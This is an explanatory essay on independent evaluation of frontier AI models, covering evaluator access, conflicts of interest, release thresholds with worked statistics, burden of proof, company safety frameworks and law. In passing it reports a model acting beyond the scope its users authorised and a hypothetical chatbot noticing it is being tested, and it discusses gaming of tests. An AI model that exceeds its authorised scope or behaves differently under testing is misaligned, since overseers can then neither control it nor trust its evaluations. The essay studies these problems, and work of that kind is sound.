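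Transluce does not have employee-like access, by its own description, but that doesn't settle how good the assessments will be. Transluce doesn't need to read anyone's messages to judge whether OpenAI's tests would catch a deceptive model. Limited access makes it harder to find faults that nobody has thought of, because the best lead may be an engineer's complaint in a channel the assessor can't see. Mowshowitz, the blogger known as thezvi, welcomed the four choices but still thought the terms broke the September promise, which seems a fair reading of both documents. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

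### Short deadlines and borrowed credibility

Outside testing benefits a developer even before it produces any findings, because the developer can say that independent experts examined the model. If the experts had only four days, that claim would be true, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses bad terms may lose its place to one that accepts them. Accepting the terms and publishing them is probably better for the public than refusing, provided the evaluator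 also states plainly what it had no time to do.

Evaluators also have interests of their own. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, describes pressure in the opposite direction, because frightening results attract media attention and so give evaluators a reason to look for them. He adds that many evaluation organisations share funders with the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. These pressures won't cancel out neatly, since one may affect how an evaluator words a report and the other which tests it runs.

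A rule against all such ties would leave few evaluators. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people who know how frontier models work have often worked with the companies that build them. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour disclosure and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a company it has assessed. They also suggest that colleagues outside the company review the embedded team's findings from time to time.

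### Whether companies respond

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined what companies do with outsiders' findings. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

They then classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the developer had publicly documented it and explicitly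 linked it to the finding.

They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). They found effects on policy for 40 of the 211, but only one involved binding action.

The study counts a company as not having responded if it repaired a fault without announcing it, or announced the repair without saying whose finding had prompted it. Companies may keep quiet for good reasons, for example to avoid telling attackers where a weakness was. The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of warnings. On this evidence alone, the share of significant findings they did nothing about could be anywhere from zero to 86%.

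A documented response also doesn't prove that the problem is gone. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in the summer pilot, and OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its working safeguards, but the two evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. The study can't include findings that evaluators reported privately and never published, and companies may have treated those better or worse than the public ones.

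The low rate of documented responses is still a problem for anyone who relies on outside evaluation, because customers can't tell an unannounced repair from no repair. Evaluators could learn more by rerunning the original test on the current model. If the attack no longer works, something has changed, though evaluators couldn't tell from a retest whether the company acted on the report. Casper and colleagues want formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, modelled on those in industries such as food and transport. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the two sets of recommendations are not entirely independent.

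### Standards, assurance levels and accreditation

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group of evaluators, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about those conditions and conflicts of interest. An AEF-1 disclosure made public that SecureBio had four days for its evaluation, and noted that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The standard is voluntary and didn't get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure let readers see the shortfall.

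The forum also wants evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no significant commercial ties with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the result. METR took no fee, but it needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a clear weakness by that standard.

A second approach is to grade audits by how much confidence they can support. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on standards for auditing AI companies, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A level describes the audit, not the company's safety, so a developer could receive a damning report at the highest level. Buyers could easily mistake "level 3" on a product page for a safety rating.

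Accreditation would add a body that checks evaluators' skill and independence and can withdraw its approval. Fathom, a nonprofit, has campaigned for laws that create "independent verification organizations" to check AI companies' work. Kim and colleagues want trained and accredited auditors, but note that the processes for this are only beginning. It is hard to decide what an accreditation exam should cover, because tests can quickly go out of date. An exam written in 2025 might have required candidates to run SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned a few months later. Rules about time, access and editorial control should last longer than a list of approved tests.

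Financial audit is the usual model for these plans. There too the client pays, but other rules help protect the auditor's independence. Charnock and colleagues mention that US audit firms must disclose in writing, before they accept a client and every year afterwards, any relationship that could affect their independence. Senior audit staff must also wait a year before they take a senior finance job at a client. Even with these rules, auditors have approved fraudulent accounts.

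The comparison with financial auditing is weaker for the work itself. An auditor can check a company's claimed bank balance with the bank, and there are accounting rules for recording it. Nobody outside an AI developer has a separate record of how safe its model is, and there is no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. A listed company also can't skip a year's audit or limit it to one branch, whereas an AI developer under a voluntary agreement can skip an evaluation or limit what it covers, except in the few cases where the law requires an audit.

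These differences suggest that evaluators should worry less about who pays them and more about what they can access and publish. An accountant takes the client's money but can demand the invoices and give an adverse opinion without the client's consent. An AI evaluator is less independent than the accountant if it works for free but tests a model the developer selected and needs approval to publish.

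## What must follow from a test result

A test result affects a release only if somebody has decided beforehand what to do about it. Otherwise, an evaluator can find a dangerous fault and publish it in full, and the developer can still release the model the next day.

A release threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, that triggers a safeguard, a delay or a refusal to release. The chatbot developer might adopt this one: "We will send the chatbot 3,000 new harmful requests. If it gives more than 15 harmful replies, the head of safety will postpone the release until a stronger filter brings the number down to 15 or fewer."

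The developer chose each part of that rule. The measure is the number of harmful replies to a certain kind of request, so if the test requests are all typed, the rule doesn't cover requests that include photographs. The level is 15, but the developer could have set it higher or lower. The head of safety makes the decision, and the head of sales would probably decide differently. The consequence is a delay, but it could have been a warning label or a smaller launch.

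The rule doesn't cover inconclusive results. Suppose the chatbot gives only nine harmful replies but says in hundreds of others that someone seems to be testing it. The chatbot would pass under the rule, though the developer may never have intended that.

### Working out the level

Kaur derives the acceptable level of risk from the harm that each of the two possible mistakes would do. Suppose that needlessly delaying a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing an unsafe one does 100. The expected harm of releasing is then 100 times the chance that the model is unsafe, and the expected harm of delaying is equal to the chance that it is safe. Releasing has the lower expected harm only if the model is more than 100 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, which means the chance that it is unsafe must be below about 1%.

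How far the test has to shift the odds depends on where they start:

required shift = cost ratio × starting odds that the model is unsafe.

If the odds start even, they have to shift a hundredfold. In Kaur's set-up, an unsafe model has a given harm rate and a safe one has half that rate. The table gives the number of clean replies needed for that shift. The last column gives the highest cost ratio at which the chatbot's 520 clean replies would justify a release.

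| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean replies needed at a cost ratio of 100 | Highest cost ratio that 520 clean replies can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 1.03 |

For a common harm, 520 replies without it are enough to justify release if releasing an unsafe model is at most 14 times as bad as delaying a safe one. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, they are enough only if the two mistakes are almost equally bad.

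The starting odds affect the amount of testing needed less than one might expect. At a harm rate of 1%, an optimist who gives the model a 10% chance of being unsafe needs 478 clean replies, and a pessimist who gives it a 90% chance needs 1,351, which is less than three times as many. If the harm is ten times rarer, each needs ten times as many clean replies.

At a harm rate of 1%, a developer that required 915 clean replies would hold back about 99 out of 100 safe models. It does better to run more prompts and allow some failures. Each failure roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 139 more clean replies offset it. With 3,000 prompts, the odds still shift a hundredfold towards the model being safe if there are 15 failures, but not if there are 16. The developer's rule takes its level from this cutoff. An unsafe model would pass that test about once in 500 attempts and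 a safe one a little over half the time, so a developer that wants safe models to pass reliably needs an even longer test.

The weak point is the assumption that a bad release is 100 times as bad as a delay. Nobody measured that ratio, and it is very different for a chatbot that might insult people than for one that might help someone start an epidemic. But a developer that refuses to name a ratio still implies one by its decision. If a harm has a rate of about 0.1% and the developer releases the model after 520 clean replies with no other evidence, it has acted as though a bad release were hardly worse than a delay. For harms too rare to test, Kaur wants developers to declare that clean results can't certify the model and to state what other evidence they rely on.

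### Who has to prove what

Tests can be inconclusive, as when METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Whoever has the burden of proof then loses. If the developer has it, the developer may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. If the regulator or the public has it, the developer may release the model until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

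One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it usually controls the tests, so it gains by testing badly if an inconclusive result permits a release. The developer also knows more about the model than anyone else and collects the revenue, while strangers would suffer much of the harm. Barnett and Thiergart put the burden on the developer, arguing that development should stop if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests.

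One argument against requiring proof that a capability is absent is that nobody can provide it. Such a rule would forbid every model, including the harmless ones, or let officials choose which doubts to overlook. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that the model helped to find, and a careful developer that waits may lose its place to a careless one. Anthropic's chief executive makes a version of this last argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

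These objections count against demanding certainty, but they don't show that the developer should get the benefit of the doubt. Courts put the burden of proof on one side and require more proof to imprison someone than to settle a debt. The proof required of a developer can likewise depend on how bad each kind of error would be relative to the other. Modest evidence should satisfy everybody if the worst outcome is a rude reply, but if it is an epidemic, the developer should have to produce a great deal, and it is better placed than anyone to do so. The argument from competition is also much weaker against a law than against one company's promise, because a law binds careless competitors too, at least within the same country.

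When a test result is inconclusive, the developer also has options between full release and withholding the model. It can offer the model to a few hundred vetted customers, or release it with the safeguards it would need if the danger were real, as several companies did in 2025 out of concern about biological weapons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also committed to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which is built around a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of those reports, with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*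 (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it better to withdraw a commitment openly than to break it quietly, but he concluded that the company was now relying on "reasonable-to-us arguments" in place of firm barriers. Anthropic could drop the pledge, in place since 2023, without anyone else's agreement, which is the main weakness of a threshold that a company sets for itself.

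The new policy still contains thresholds, and the one for AI systems that speed up AI research became relevant within months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting this threshold in the July version. Anthropic must observe or expect that capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than, for instance, more computing power.

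Neither condition is a test score, so people can look at the same evidence and disagree. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic agreed on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The filing says the company has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, and that the assessment was uncertain.

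Outsiders can't check who was right. METR saw extensive private data for a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the public still has to take the company's word on when its own threshold applies.

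On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted "proactively", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

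The company paused even though it had dropped its pledge to do so, which counts against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite. But Amodei described the delay as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard, and did not say that the threshold required it. A customer or a government can't rely on such a choice, because the company may choose differently next time.

### Two OpenAI models

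OpenAI's safety framework has a level called Critical for the most dangerous capabilities. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

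That sequence makes more sense if the threshold is meant to trigger safeguards rather than block release. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. The August pause is more interesting, because OpenAI treated an inconclusive result as a bad one and so accepted the burden of proof. Whether the release was safe then depended on how well the restrictions worked, which classifying the model couldn't establish.

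OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. It shelved the release after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a test result stopping a product. The tests evaluated a propensity, whereas most published thresholds concern capabilities. The reports don't state what level the model had to reach, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close it came.

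In both cases the tests mattered to the decision, and in both cases OpenAI decided how much.

### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

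The researchers looked for paired thresholds, where a model that reaches a certain level of capability must have safeguards at a matching level, and the company should stop if it can't provide them. Few frameworks come close. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A developer that promises to avoid "severe" harm without defining "severe" has not yet set a level of acceptable risk. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others may follow without breaking any promise.

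A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could do much better with methods that some of them already use. The gap is largest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. The median score for naming an executive responsible for risk was zero, although doing so requires no scientific progress.

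The researchers scored only what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They also took their criteria from industries with decades of practice, which made low scores likely. The study dates from 2025, so Anthropic's 34% is for its earlier policy, which included the pledge it has since dropped.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, laws in Europe and California required the largest developers to evaluate their models and explain how they manage the risks, but let them set most of the thresholds themselves.

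Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining these providers in August 2026. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Signatories also commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

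The Act is stricter about thresholds for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applications. Article 9 requires their providers to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which is close to the rule the chatbot developer wrote. But an amendment that took effect in July postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

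California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and use test results in decisions to deploy a model. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises legally binding. The SaferAI researchers report fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. A finding that a company broke its promises might damage it more than the fine.

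A law of this kind also rewards companies for promising less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that it was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework makes no binding commitments about the models it uses internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the complaint along with Amodei's defence of the company's wider record, which includes its support for SB 53. Anthropic may have had other reasons, but lawmakers could remove the incentive by setting a minimum that every framework must meet.

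New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 agreed to an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. A company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment under the accord, and it risks a lawsuit under SB 53 only if it also breaks its own framework. No particular test result makes a release unlawful in either case.

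Amodei now proposes a law that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would take the decision away from the developer, and a great deal of money would depend on the details of the test.

### When the score becomes the target

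People who distrust thresholds often cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Applied to evaluations, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once a release depends on a score, the developer gains when the score falls on the right side of the line.
2. It is often cheaper to change the score than to change the property the score is meant to measure.
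3. So some developers will change the score, and it will then say less about the property than it did before anything depended on it.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a test result that did not hold outside the test. The cars had to meet emissions limits in a laboratory, so Volkswagen fitted them with software that detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

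An AI developer can spoil a test without intending to cheat, just by fixing the failures it reveals. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to three of 520 test prompts. The developer trains it to refuse those three, reruns the test and gets a clean result. If the chatbot still fails on 0.5% of similar prompts, a fresh set of 520 would have come out clean only about 7% of the time.

Unlike on ordinary benchmarks, a developer wants a low score on tests for dangerous capabilities. The easiest way to get one is to stop trying to elicit more capability from the model, and a tired team two weeks before a launch may do that without anybody telling it to.

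A company can also revise its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists two that changed since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Revision can be legitimate, since first attempts at a threshold are often badly drawn. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it and seems harmless. He would like developers to honour such thresholds anyway. There is a good practical reason to do so, since a company that makes an exception whenever it feels sure will also make one when it is sure but wrong.

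None of this is a good argument for removing the consequences. Without limits on emissions, Volkswagen would have had less reason to clean up its engines. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. The equivalent for a chatbot is to compare its test results with its behaviour in real use.

Other protections have to be in place before the test. Kaur recommends that developers register in advance the harms they will test for, the rates they want to detect, how they will choose prompts and the criteria for the decision. This makes a bad score much harder to explain away. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep sets of test prompts that developers never see. That would have prevented the chatbot's misleading second result, provided the body drew new prompts for every attempt and limited the number of attempts.

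The remedy for moving thresholds is a public log with the reason for each change, and a rule that a new threshold applies only to models trained after it is set. Testers can address weak elicitation by publishing their results on positive controls. Developers could at least publish the exact numbers of harmful replies and trials. Kaur found only one result that gave both in nine public disclosures by leading developers.

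If a release is allowed with 15 harmful replies but postponed with 16, a developer with 16 has a strong incentive to dispute one of them, and at least one is nearly always borderline. The developer gains less from winning that dispute if the consequences come in steps, for example a stronger filter above 10, a limited launch above 15 and a postponement above 25. The people who mark the replies should not know the running total.
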